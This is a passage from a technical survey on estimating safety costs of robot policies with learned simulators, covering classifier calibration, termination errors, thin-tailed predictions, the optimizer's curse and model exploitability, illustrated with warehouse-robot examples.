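where $p$ is the true probability. To balance the classes at a violation rate of 0.1 percent, $w$ has to be 999. An ordinary step with a true probability of 0.1 percent then gets 50 percent, and one with 1 percent gets 91 percent. The evaluator can undo this by computing $p = p_w / (p_w + w(1-p_w))$, and should then check the result on held-out data with no weights.

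*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) uses a milder version. Its model simulates a game in which an agent delivers a message and avoids an enemy. As the policy improved, it rarely lost, so the training data contained few failed episodes. Nguyen and Lee weighted each type of episode by the inverse square root of its frequency. If 1 percent of episodes fail, each failed episode gets about 10 times the weight of a successful one, and a model that fitted these weights exactly would predict a failure rate of about 9 percent. They average the returns of 60 simulated episodes to decide whether a policy needs more training, so exaggerated failures mostly lead to unnecessary training. In a safety estimate, they would make the cost about nine times too high in this example. Early in training, when successes are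 rare, the same weighting exaggerates successes.

Label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values, has a similar side effect. Kim tried smoothing levels from 0.01 to 0.2. In the standard form, a level of 0.01 changes the target for a safe step from 0 to 0.005. The model then predicts about 0.6 percent for a step whose true crash probability is 0.1 percent. Over 100 such steps, the chance of a simulated crash rises from about 10 to 45 percent.

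Another approach sets the cut-off so that the share of flagged transitions matches the share in the log. *FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) does this for termination to generate extra training data for robot policies. Matching the log's rate makes sense there because the generated data are meant to resemble the log. In a safety estimate, the evaluator has to choose the cut-off on the log and keep it fixed, because choosing it again on each candidate's rollouts would give every candidate the logging policy's violation rate. Even with a fixed cut-off, a match between predicted and logged totals is not evidence of accuracy, because the evaluator chose the cut-off to produce that match.

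Campa and colleagues also replace the neural head with 50 decision trees. In their locomotion tasks, an episode ends when a coordinate such as the robot's torso height leaves a fixed range. This happens in under 1 percent of transitions in some of the logs. A neural network tends to blur such a sharp boundary, whereas a tree splits the data at a definite value of one coordinate. They train every tree on the full dataset. The more common practice of training each tree on a random resample can leave out rare events. If a log contains two crashes, for example, about 14 percent of resamples contain neither. Trees are less suited to a limit on the distance between a robot and a worker, because that distance depends on four coordinates and the trees would have to approximate the limit with many small steps.

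Each of these heads learns from real states but has to make predictions from simulated ones, a mismatch that Campa and colleagues note in their own system. Nguyen and Lee address it by running their model forward several steps during training and teaching the heads to predict the recorded signals from the simulated states. An evaluator should also measure recall on simulated states, by simulating a few steps from just before a logged violation and checking whether the head still detects it.

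### Writing the cost function when the log has no violations

A classifier cannot learn to detect violations from a log that contains none. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* replaces the classifier with a function that a language model writes from a description of the hazard. The method checks each draft against the data and generates a new one, up to ten times, until the function flags all of the roughly 100 known violations and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe records.

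In one task, a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch pillars. Its sensors give the distance to the nearest object in each of 16 directions. The first draft flagged too few safe records and the second too many:

| Draft | Flags hazards within | Flags pillars within | Safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
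| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Final version |

These checks lowered the average cost of the policies that the method trained. Across 17 tasks with a cost limit of 1, the average was 1.45 with no revisions and 0.60 with up to ten rounds.

The function is meant to make policies cautious, so using it unchanged would inflate a cost estimate. Because it flags at least 10 percent of safe records, a 100-step delivery like those in an accident-free log would have a simulated cost of 10 or more. The method also uses five dynamics models and counts a simulated step as unsafe if any one of them predicts a flagged state, which raises the total further. An evaluator should instead write two functions, one that applies the stated limit exactly and produces the estimate, and one that uses a wider margin to show how often the candidate comes close to the limit. If the first returns zero and the second returns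 a large number, a small error in the predicted positions could hide real violations.

### How wrong endings change the total

The termination signal determines how many steps a rollout has, and so how much cost it can accumulate. If the model misses a crash, the rollout continues as if the robot were safe, and if it predicts termination too early, the rollout omits all later steps.

Suppose a delivery lasts up to 100 steps. At each step, the robot has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, which has a safety cost of 1, and a 0.2 percent chance of crashing, which has a safety cost of 10 and ends the delivery. The table shows the expected safety cost with correct signals and with three kinds of error.

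| Simulated endings | Average steps | Alarm cost | Crash cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.7 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.72 |
| Half of the crashes missed | 95.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 1% false endings per step, no charge | 58.4 | 0.58 | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| 1% false endings per step, charged as crashes | 58.4 | 0.58 | 7.01 | 7.59 |

When the simulator misses crashes, the alarm cost rises slightly because the robot keeps driving, but the total falls because the omitted crash costs are much larger. If termination added no cost, missed crashes would raise the total instead. False terminations lower the total unless the simulator adds a cost for them, in which case they raise it greatly.

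Omitting the cost of a crash can also make the worst policies look the safest. Without that cost, a policy that crashes on the tenth step of every delivery would have an expected cost of 0.1, compared with 1 for a policy that completes every delivery. An evaluator therefore needs to know what each recorded ending means, because a completed delivery and a crash both end the episode, as do a patient's discharge and death.

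A dynamics model can miss crashes because of how the log stores the end of an episode. Campa and colleagues found that the final record of an episode in their data paired the state before a fall with the starting state of the next episode. A model trained on such records could learn that a crash returns the robot safely to its starting state. They dropped these records when training the next-state model, which prevents this error but leaves the model with no examples of a robot falling. It is better for the operator to log the actual state at the moment of the crash.

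A softer treatment of endings reduces the noise. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) trains a simulated humanoid with 56 joints, whose episodes end when any part other than a foot touches the floor. Predicted endings were noisy, and stopping a rollout at each one would make its value estimates vary widely. The method instead lets every rollout continue and gives later steps less weight as the predicted probabilities of termination accumulate. For a safety cost, the corresponding formula is

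$$\hat C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, w_t\, \hat c_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{k<t} (1-\hat d_k)$$

where $\hat d_k$ is the predicted probability that the episode ends at step $k$, and $\hat c_t$ includes the crash charge multiplied by the probability of a crash. This removes the randomness of individual endings but not any bias in their probabilities. If the head gives every safe step a 0.5 percent chance of ending, the last step of a 500-step episode has a weight of only 8 percent. The method also turns each rollout into an average over possible endings, so the evaluator can no longer count how many episodes went over the budget.

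### Tuning for precision

Kim chose the Atari reward classifiers strictly by precision, the share of predicted events that are real, because policies trained inside the model can learn to chase wrongly predicted rewards and then fail in the real game. Kim considers a missed reward less harmful. For the termination classifiers, Kim used a similar strategy to keep simulated episodes from ending too early. The approach worked, as the trained policies recovered a median of 77 percent of the expert's advantage over random play.

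In a safety estimate, the same choice makes the dangerous error more likely, because missing a violation makes a policy look safer than it is, while missing a reward makes it look worse. In all but two of Kim's 26 games, rewards are never negative, so losing a life shows up only as the end of an episode. If the termination classifier misses that ending, the only sign of danger is lost.

For the tilt alarm, the head has a recall of 60 percent and a precision of 55 percent at the original cut-off. A stricter cut-off that lowered recall to 20 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.001 percent would raise precision to 95 percent, so a developer tuning for precision would prefer it. But for the candidate with a true alarm rate of 1 percent, the predicted rate would fall from 0.65 to 0.2 percent. Similarly, a termination head that caught only a fifth of the crashes in the delivery example would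 lead to an estimated total cost of 1.37, about half of the true 2.72.

An evaluator who reuses a model built for training policies should therefore find out how its developers chose the cut-offs. If they tuned for precision, the evaluator can lower the cut-offs, or discard them and recalibrate the probabilities on held-out data, before running the candidate policy.

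## Average predictions and underestimated tail risk

A simulator with accurate violation and termination signals can still produce too few accidents if its predicted states vary too little. In the extreme case, the model always predicts the average next state for a given state and action instead of sampling from the possible ones. Accidents tend to happen when the outcome is far from the average, so such a model may never simulate one.

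### How averaging removes a collision

Training on squared error produces a mean-predicting model. If $X$ is the real outcome and $m$ is the prediction, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-m)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-m\big)^2$$

The second term is zero when $m$ is the average. The first term does not depend on $m$, so a model trained with this loss does not learn how widely the outcomes vary.

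Suppose a robot's clearance when passing a rack is normally distributed, with an average of 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and a value below zero means a collision. The model predicts 1.0 metre on every pass, and therefore no collisions. In reality, the robot collides whenever the clearance is more than 2.5 standard deviations below average, which has a 0.6 percent chance of happening on each pass. Over 50 independent passes, the chance of at least one collision is about 27 percent.

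Jensen's inequality gives a general result for any convex cost $c$, meaning one whose curve bends upwards:

$$c\big(\mathbb{E}[X]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\big]$$

When a cost is convex, the cost of the average outcome is never more than the average cost. For example, a near-miss cost might be 0 beyond half a metre, reach 1 at contact and keep rising with the force of impact. This cost could be zero at the average clearance and still average 0.04 per pass. A robot that made two such passes on each delivery would average 0.08 per delivery, over a budget of 0.05, but its simulated cost would be zero if the model predicted only the average clearance.

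A collision count jumps from 0 to 1, so it is not convex and Jensen's inequality does not apply. The direction of the error depends on which side of the collision boundary the average prediction lies on. The standard deviation is fixed at 0.4 metres throughout the table.

| Average clearance | True collision chance | Mean model's collision chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 m | 11% | 0% |
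| 0.1 m | 40% | 0% |
| −0.1 m | 60% | 100% |
| −0.5 m | 89% | 100% |

The mean model overstates the collision rate when the average outcome is a collision. Otherwise it gives a rate of zero, whether the policy collides on 0.6 percent of passes or 40 percent. More rollouts do not help, because all rollouts from the same starting state are identical unless the policy is stochastic.

### Evidence from weather records

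Weather forecasting provides good measurements of this effect because forecasters learn what happened. AI weather models typically train on squared or absolute error, which favours predicting the mean or the median. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these models with a physics-based model on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. The table shows how many records each model predicted for every record that occurred.

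| Record | Physics-based model | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.52 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Cold | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Wind | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it forecasts extremes about as often as they occur, except for extreme heat, which it forecasts too often. The AI models missed 65 to 96 percent of the records, while the physics-based model missed 47 to 62 percent. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models carried roughly the same information about where extremes were likely. The AI models mainly got the frequencies wrong, and a safety cost depends directly on frequencies.

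Which model looked best depended on the score. The physics-based model scored best when only records that had occurred were counted, because that score ignores false alarms. At longer lead times, it scored worst on a version of squared error that focuses on extremes. This second score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, so a developer who used it to choose a safety simulator could end up with one that simulates too few accidents.

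*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains why training flattens the extremes. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm is and once where it isn't. Suppose the true value and the forecast both average 0, the true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the true value. The expected squared error is $1 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma$, which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast has half the standard deviation of the true value. If both are normally distributed, the true value exceeds 2 about 2.3 percent of the time, but the forecast does so only 0.003 percent of the time.

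Changing the loss can partly correct the underestimation of extremes. In *FastNet* (2025), a model fine-tuned on squared error significantly underestimated the peak winds of Hurricane Ian in September 2022. A version with a modified loss could predict extremes better, but showed signs of overestimating wind in extreme events.

### A middle outcome that fits better than the truth

The weather models predict averages because their loss scores a single predicted value. Some losses favour an average even when the model can sample. In the warehouse version of Jiang's counterexample, with the worker at the junction, a model that kept the worker in the middle had a loss of 1/4 under the loss used in the game-playing system MuZero, while the true model, which samples left or right, had a loss of 1/2. Jiang adds that the middle state could have a small real probability, so the result does not depend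 on that state being missing from the log.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace the problem to the variance of the model's predictions, which appears as an extra term in the expected loss. In Jiang's example, this term adds 1/4 to the true model's loss and nothing to the wrong model's. A model can therefore lower its loss by varying less than the real environment, even when the data cover every state and action. They correct this by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss.

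In Jiang's example, the correction produces only a tie, with a loss of 1/4 for each model. Both models predict the right average cost for each replayed action, and replayed actions do not show what cost a policy that watches the worker would incur. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict one-step expected values in a random environment. An evaluator could therefore get the right expected cost from a model with no information about the spread of costs.

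### Models that sample but have thin tails

Sampling from a predicted distribution avoids the zero estimates in the clearance table, but the distribution's tails may still be too thin. A Gaussian head, which predicts a mean and a variance, fixes the shape of the tails in advance. Suppose the clearance follows a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a mean of 2.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A collision is then five standard deviations from the mean and happens about once in 600 passes. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance predicts about one collision in 3.5 million passes.

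Closer to the average, the Gaussian overestimates the risk instead. If the average clearance were only 0.4 metres, the Gaussian would give a 16 percent chance of collision when the true chance is 9 percent. Gaussian heads can also learn too much noise. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) tested a simulated system that spends about 82 percent of its recorded time in a slow zone. With likelihood training, larger errors in the rarely recorded fast zone inflated the learned noise. Training on a score whose penalty grows only linearly with large errors gave noise close to the true level.

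The standard Gaussian head treats the dimensions of the state as independent, which matters more for accidents further out in the tail. Suppose an accident happens when a robot and a pallet truck both overshoot by at least two standard deviations. Each overshoot has a probability of 2.3 percent, so an independent model gives the accident a probability of 0.05 percent. If a wet floor gives the overshoots a correlation of 0.9, the true probability is about 1.3 percent, or 26 times as high.

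A model can also get the noise right at every step and still underestimate how far the robot drifts over a whole delivery. Suppose an uneven load pulls the robot sideways by an amount that is constant within each delivery but varies between deliveries, with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres per step. The robot navigates by counting wheel turns and does not correct for the pull. After 100 steps, its sideways position has a standard deviation of 40 centimetres, which gives the 0.6 percent collision chance of the first example. If the state does not include the load, a model that draws fresh noise with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres at each step fits the one-step data perfectly. But in its rollouts the pulls mostly cancel, so the standard deviation after 100 steps is only 4 centimetres and the rack is 25 standard deviations away.

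Testing one-step predictions would not reveal this error. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the spread of final positions in logged and simulated deliveries, and can then fix the model by drawing the pull once per rollout. Redrawing at each step can also cause the opposite error. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that drawing new model parameters at each step, to represent uncertainty about the model, makes the total variance of the rollouts too large.

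### Generators with missing extremes

Diffusion models and other deep generators can produce much more complicated distributions than a Gaussian head can, but most start from Gaussian noise. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that this limits how heavy their tails can be. A finite network can magnify differences between inputs by at most a fixed factor, so the probability of an output far from the average falls at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. More data or a larger network does not remove this limit.

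Tam and Dunson trained several generators on 10,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The generated samples matched the centre of the data but contained no outliers. A generator trained on 16 years of daily stock-index returns reproduced the correlation between two indices but not the largest movements. The theorem is less informative about a warehouse, where walls limit every distance and no tail is infinitely long. It does not establish how well a trained model fits the rare events there, which remains an open question.

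Researchers have proposed several ways to improve tail estimates. Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, replace the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and estimate extremes in weather data better than standard diffusion models do. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) reports that an earlier method with heavy-tailed noise made training unstable. It instead compresses the data with a logarithm before training and reverses this on the generated samples. Tail estimates also vary between versions of the same model saved during training, so *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) combines samples from several versions.

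Generators can also drop ordinary outcomes. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) tested six video models on nine scenes with known probabilities, such as a die roll or a person turning left or right at a junction, and generated 32 videos per model and scene. Of the 44 model-scene pairs with enough usable videos, 28 differed from the known probabilities by more than chance could explain, usually because a few outcomes appeared too often. In Veo 3.1's videos, the die always showed the same face and the person always turned the same way. If a simulator always showed a warehouse worker turning the same way, a policy that took the other side would have a simulated collision cost of zero.

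Two other models came close to an even split at the junction, so the failure isn't universal. But the test is too small to measure rare events. A roulette ball should land on green about once in 37 spins, so on average it would do so less than once in 32 videos. To conclude that a model's collision rate was below 0.6 percent, an evaluator would need about 480 videos without a collision. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a generator can show a rare event without giving it a reliable probability. It says that testing how often events occur in long rollouts that respond to actions is an open problem.

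### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

To measure the tail, the evaluator needs a number other than the expected cost. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost $v$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of episodes cost $v$ or less. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes. For an episode's total cost $C$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{v : \Pr(C \le v) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du$$

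The table gives both measures for the two policies in the first section that have the same expected cost.

| Policy | Expected cost | VaR, 95% | CVaR, 95% | VaR, 99% | CVaR, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scrape in 5% of deliveries | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten collisions in 0.5% of deliveries | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

At the 95 percent level, neither measure distinguishes the policies. At 99 percent, the value at risk makes the second policy look safer because its bad deliveries are too rare to affect that measure. Only the conditional value at risk reflects how bad they are. The right level therefore depends on how rare the accidents that matter are.

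The expected cost can be enough when a policy runs many times and good and bad episodes average out. Rigter (2022) makes this point about randomness between runs in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The expected cost would suit scrapes that are cheap to repair. Rigter's counterexample is a treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few.

The evaluator can easily compute both measures from rollouts by sorting the simulated episode costs, reading off the 99th percentile and averaging the worst 1 percent. But a simulator can get the expected cost right and still get these measures wrong. If it spread the second policy's collisions independently across deliveries, the expected cost would still be 0.05, but the conditional value at risk at 99 percent would fall from 5 to about 1.1. This could happen if the ten collisions share a cause, such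 as a failed sensor, and the model resamples that cause at every step.

### Estimating the distribution without a simulator

Some model-free methods also estimate a distribution of outcomes, which the evaluator can compare with the rollouts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) do this for single decisions in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. They estimate the candidate policy's whole outcome distribution from the log, then calculate the conditional value at risk and other measures from it.

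Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. Their method resembles fitted Q-evaluation, but the network takes a quantile level $\tau$ as an extra input and outputs that quantile of the future return. The training target for each logged transition is the recorded reward plus a discounted random draw from the previous round's distribution at the next state. The loss weights the error by $\tau$ if the prediction is too low and by $1-\tau$ if it is too high. Kuang and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole distribution with about as much data as conventional methods need for the expected value alone.

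The proof measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which averages over all quantiles, so a large error in the worst 1 percent of episodes adds little to the distance. The two policies in the last table are only 0.09 apart by this measure, although their conditional values at risk at 99 percent differ by 4. The proof also relies on a condition that holds when the outcomes have a probability density that stays well above zero. Collision counts are discrete and have no density, and the density of a continuous outcome is close to zero in a thin tail. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the tail, which is the part a safety evaluator needs to estimate.

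In the cart-pole task, the estimated distribution matched the true one well when the log came entirely from the candidate policy, but the error grew as the share of random actions in the log increased. In a one-step problem with heavy-tailed rewards, averaging 32 quantiles cut the mean squared error of the expected value estimate from 0.0113 to 0.0009. These experiments did not test estimates of value at risk or conditional value at risk.

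Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked whether learned return distributions describe real risks, using agents that play simplified Atari games. Prasad selected states where an agent's distributions implied that its two best actions differed in risk, and replayed each action 2,000 times in the real game. Depending on the algorithm and game, the replays contradicted 40 to 95 percent of the strongest predicted differences and confirmed almost none. In a test game with known gambles, the same audit confirmed 96 to 100 percent of the strongest predicted differences. Combining several networks, training for risk and recalibrating did not solve the problem.

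Prasad does not extend this result to learned simulators without further tests. The first version of the audit had a mistake that could affect any check against a reference simulator. It copied the game's random-number generator along with the game's state, so all the replays had the same future. The real risk therefore appeared to be zero, and the audit wrongly classed every predicted risk as false.

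## Evaluating a policy in the model it was trained against

The previous sections took the candidate policy as given, but developers often choose or train a policy in a learned simulator and then estimate its safety cost in the same simulator. That estimate tends to be too low, even when the simulator's errors average out to zero, because selection and training favour policies whose costs the simulator happens to underestimate.

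### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They showed that someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a warehouse has 20 versions of its robot policy, and each would cause 10 near misses a day. The simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate for any one version averages 10, but the lowest of the 20 estimates averages about 6.3. If the budget is 8 near misses a day, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one version appears to meet it, although none does.

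| Versions compared | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 40% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 82% |
| 20 | 6.3 | 97% |
| 100 | 5.0 | almost 100% |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. In terms of costs, let $i$ be the version with the lowest estimate and $j$ the version with the lowest true cost. Then $\hat C_i \le \hat C_j$ and $C_i \ge C_j$, so

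$$\hat C_i - C_i \le \hat C_j - C_j$$

The noise doesn't affect which version is $j$, so the right side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The error for the chosen version, on the left side, therefore averages zero or less.

The effect is largest when the options are equally good and shrinks as they move apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, raised the average error from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. At that spacing, if three versions had true costs of 8, 10 and 12, the estimate for the chosen one would be about 1.1 too low on average, and the choice would be wrong 27 percent of the time.

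The curse is weaker when the options share errors. If the simulator understates the risk at a junction that all 20 versions cross equally often, every estimate falls by the same amount and the choice does not change. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the lowest estimate in the example would average 8.1 instead of 6.3. But the shared error remains, and in any one simulator it may make all 20 versions look safer than they are.

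Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with a prior expectation. In the example, the 20 estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2, which is as much as noise alone would produce. An evaluator who knew the size of the noise could infer that the versions hardly differ, and pull the lowest estimate most of the way back to the average of 10. Ben-Haim points out that the evaluator needs a source for the prior. The choice of prior matters for safety, because pulling an estimate towards the log's average accident rate, as fitted models do where data are thin, can lower it further.

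### Training as a much larger search

A developer who trains a policy in the simulator searches through far more than 20 options. With 100 places in the warehouse and four possible actions at each, there are about $10^{60}$ different policies. Without testing them one by one, the training algorithm can choose the action with the lowest estimated cost at each place, and so it can benefit from a favourable error at every place.

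Suppose every delivery passes each of the 100 places once and every action adds 0.1 to the cost, so every policy has a true cost of 10. The simulator's estimate of the cost of each action at each place has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a policy fixed in advance, these errors mostly cancel, and the estimated total has a standard deviation of 0.2. An evaluator who checked the simulator on such policies would find it accurate to about 2 percent.

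The trained policy takes the lowest of four estimates at each place, which averages 1.03 standard deviations below the true value. Its estimated cost therefore averages 7.9, just under the budget of 8. The error is about ten times the typical error for a fixed policy in the same simulator.

### Four safeguards that do not suffice

Bastani and colleagues, who call the effect the winner's curse, surveyed how often researchers evaluate a policy with the kind of model that produced it. They searched *Management Science* by keyword for articles from 2015 to 2024, screened the titles and abstracts of the 875 results with a language model, and read the remaining 111 articles in full. In 55 of these, researchers fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision, and reported the improvement. In all but two of the 55, they estimated the improvement with a model, and in 35 they used the exact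 model they had optimized against.

Many of the 53 articles gave no justification. Of those that did, 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 the stability of its results and 7 its calibration. Nine articles reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimization. The survey covers a single journal, and most of its articles used simple statistical models instead of neural simulators. However, 16 of the articles concerned healthcare, where an overstated benefit can harm patients.

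Bastani and colleagues examine four safeguards that seem sufficient in combination. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated on held-out data, the logging policy assigned actions at random, the model class is rich enough to contain the truth, and the evaluator fits a separate model to separate data. The reasoning is that an unbiased model that had no part in choosing the policy will give an unbiased estimate. It fails because a model can be accurate on average and still be biased for the actions that the new policy takes. For a policy $\pi$ and situations $x$, the bias is

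$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat c(x,\pi(x)) - c(x,\pi(x))\big]$$

where $\hat c$ is the cost in the evaluation model and $c$ is the true cost. A held-out test measures the error over the logged actions, which may hardly overlap with those of $\pi$.

One of their two examples can be restated for a robot's brakes. The chance of a collision falls steadily from 1 with no braking to 0 at 99 percent of full force, then climbs back to 1 at full force, where the wheels lock. The log contains unlimited data with randomly chosen braking forces. A straight line fitted to this log has a typical error of 0.06 and predicts a collision chance of 0.005 at full force. A policy that minimizes the predicted collision chance therefore brakes at full force and collides every time. A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical, so using separate data for evaluation does not expose the mistake.

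A richer model could learn that the wheels lock, but developers have to regularize rich models to keep them from fitting noise. The two-city regression from an earlier section is an example of a regularized model. It halves its estimate of a personal characteristic's effect in the second city, which has few records, so an optimizer sends people there if their characteristic lowers the outcome. The predicted improvement is about a fifth of the effect's size, but the true improvement is zero. Models fitted to separate samples make the same mistake. The error would disappear with enough records from the second city.

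### A 60 percent gain from nothing

To test the safeguards in a realistic case, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees. Two research groups had used employment models to propose better placements and estimated that these would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. The simulation copies the American setting of one of these studies but makes improvement impossible, because each person's chance of finding work is the average of a personal part and a location part. As long as every location fills its quota, moving people changes who finds work but not how many do.

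In each run, the simulation assigned 33,000 past refugees at random to 43 locations, and their data was used to train a prediction model. An optimizer then placed 1,000 new refugees according to the model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues repeated this 250 times for each of three types of model, and all three gave false gains. The boosted decision tree method from one of the original studies gave gains of around 60 percent.

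They then evaluated the placements with models refitted to resampled versions of the training data. With penalized logistic regression, the false gain was at least as large as before. With boosted trees, it shrank but stayed large. With random forests, it mostly disappeared, though it remained large in other versions of the simulation. Importance sampling was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to be conclusive. Bastani and colleagues call this "medium data", where there are enough records to fit a convincing model but too few to check the policy without one.

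In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used real data to test their own estimates from one of the original studies. They compared the model's figures with estimates that use the recorded outcomes. The actual employment rate was 33.7 percent.

| Method | Estimated gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2 | none given |
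| Importance sampling | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |

Bansak and colleagues find no evidence of the winner's curse in these results or in similar ones from newer data. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, leaving the optimizer few exaggerated gains to pick. This explanation is reasonable, and it shows that optimizing against a model does not always inflate the estimate. But the intervals are wide enough to include no gain, so they cannot rule out a large overstatement. A safety evaluator also has less reason to expect regularization to help, because the model may understate the difference between a dangerous shortcut and a safe aisle.

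### When a model reverses two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a wrong dynamics model could at least rank policies correctly. It calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In terms of costs, the real dynamics $T$ and the learned dynamics $\hat T$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) < J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') < J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

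A model can rank every individual action correctly and still be exploitable. Suppose three routes have collision rates of 1, 4 and 10 percent, and the model predicts 1, 6 and 10 percent. A policy that always takes the middle route has a true collision rate of 4 percent, while one that takes the safest route on 60 percent of deliveries and the most dangerous on 40 percent has a true rate of 4.6 percent. In the model, their rates are 6 and 4.6 percent, so the worse policy looks better.

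The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is based on how the expected value changes as the policy changes slightly. If the models disagree about the best direction of change at some policy, a small step can improve the value in one model and worsen it in the other. If they agree everywhere, they rank all policies the same way.

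The theorem also holds if the developer considers only near-optimal policies or only almost deterministic ones. It does not apply to a short, fixed list of policies. A wrong model may well rank such a list correctly, but the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees this. The paper's results assume finite numbers of states and actions.

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they reverse a pair of policies whose values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models. Let the per-step cost lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the learned model misplaces for any state and action. Write $h$ for the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Solved for the size of the reversal, the paper's result is that reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ cannot occur as long as

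$$\frac{\delta\,h\,(h-1)}{1+\delta\,(h-1)} \le \varepsilon$$

The longest effective horizon that meets this condition is the safe horizon.

If the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability, reversals larger than one unit of cost are impossible up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. The same guarantee at a horizon of about 100 steps requires a model that misplaces at most 0.01 percent. If the model misplaces 1 percent at that horizon, the formula rules out only reversals larger than 49.75, when the largest possible cost is 100. This bound equals the tight bound from the simulation lemma, on which the theorem builds.

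These results show that harmful reversals exist, but they do not show that training will find them or that they will be large. Ranking policies correctly also does not ensure that the chosen policy meets a budget. A simulator that halved the cost of every policy would rank every pair correctly, but it would estimate a cost of 5 for a policy with a true cost of 10, so the policy would appear to meet a budget of 8.

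### Overestimated values with a perfect model

Overly optimistic values during training can have causes other than an inaccurate model. Many offline methods combine short rollouts from logged states with a learned value function for the remaining steps, and penalize actions where the dynamics model is uncertain. If model error were the only problem, these methods should work best with perfect dynamics.

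In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. Performance fell sharply on most of the nine datasets they tested. The table shows three of these datasets, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Simulated robot | Score with learned model | Score with true dynamics |
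|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 |

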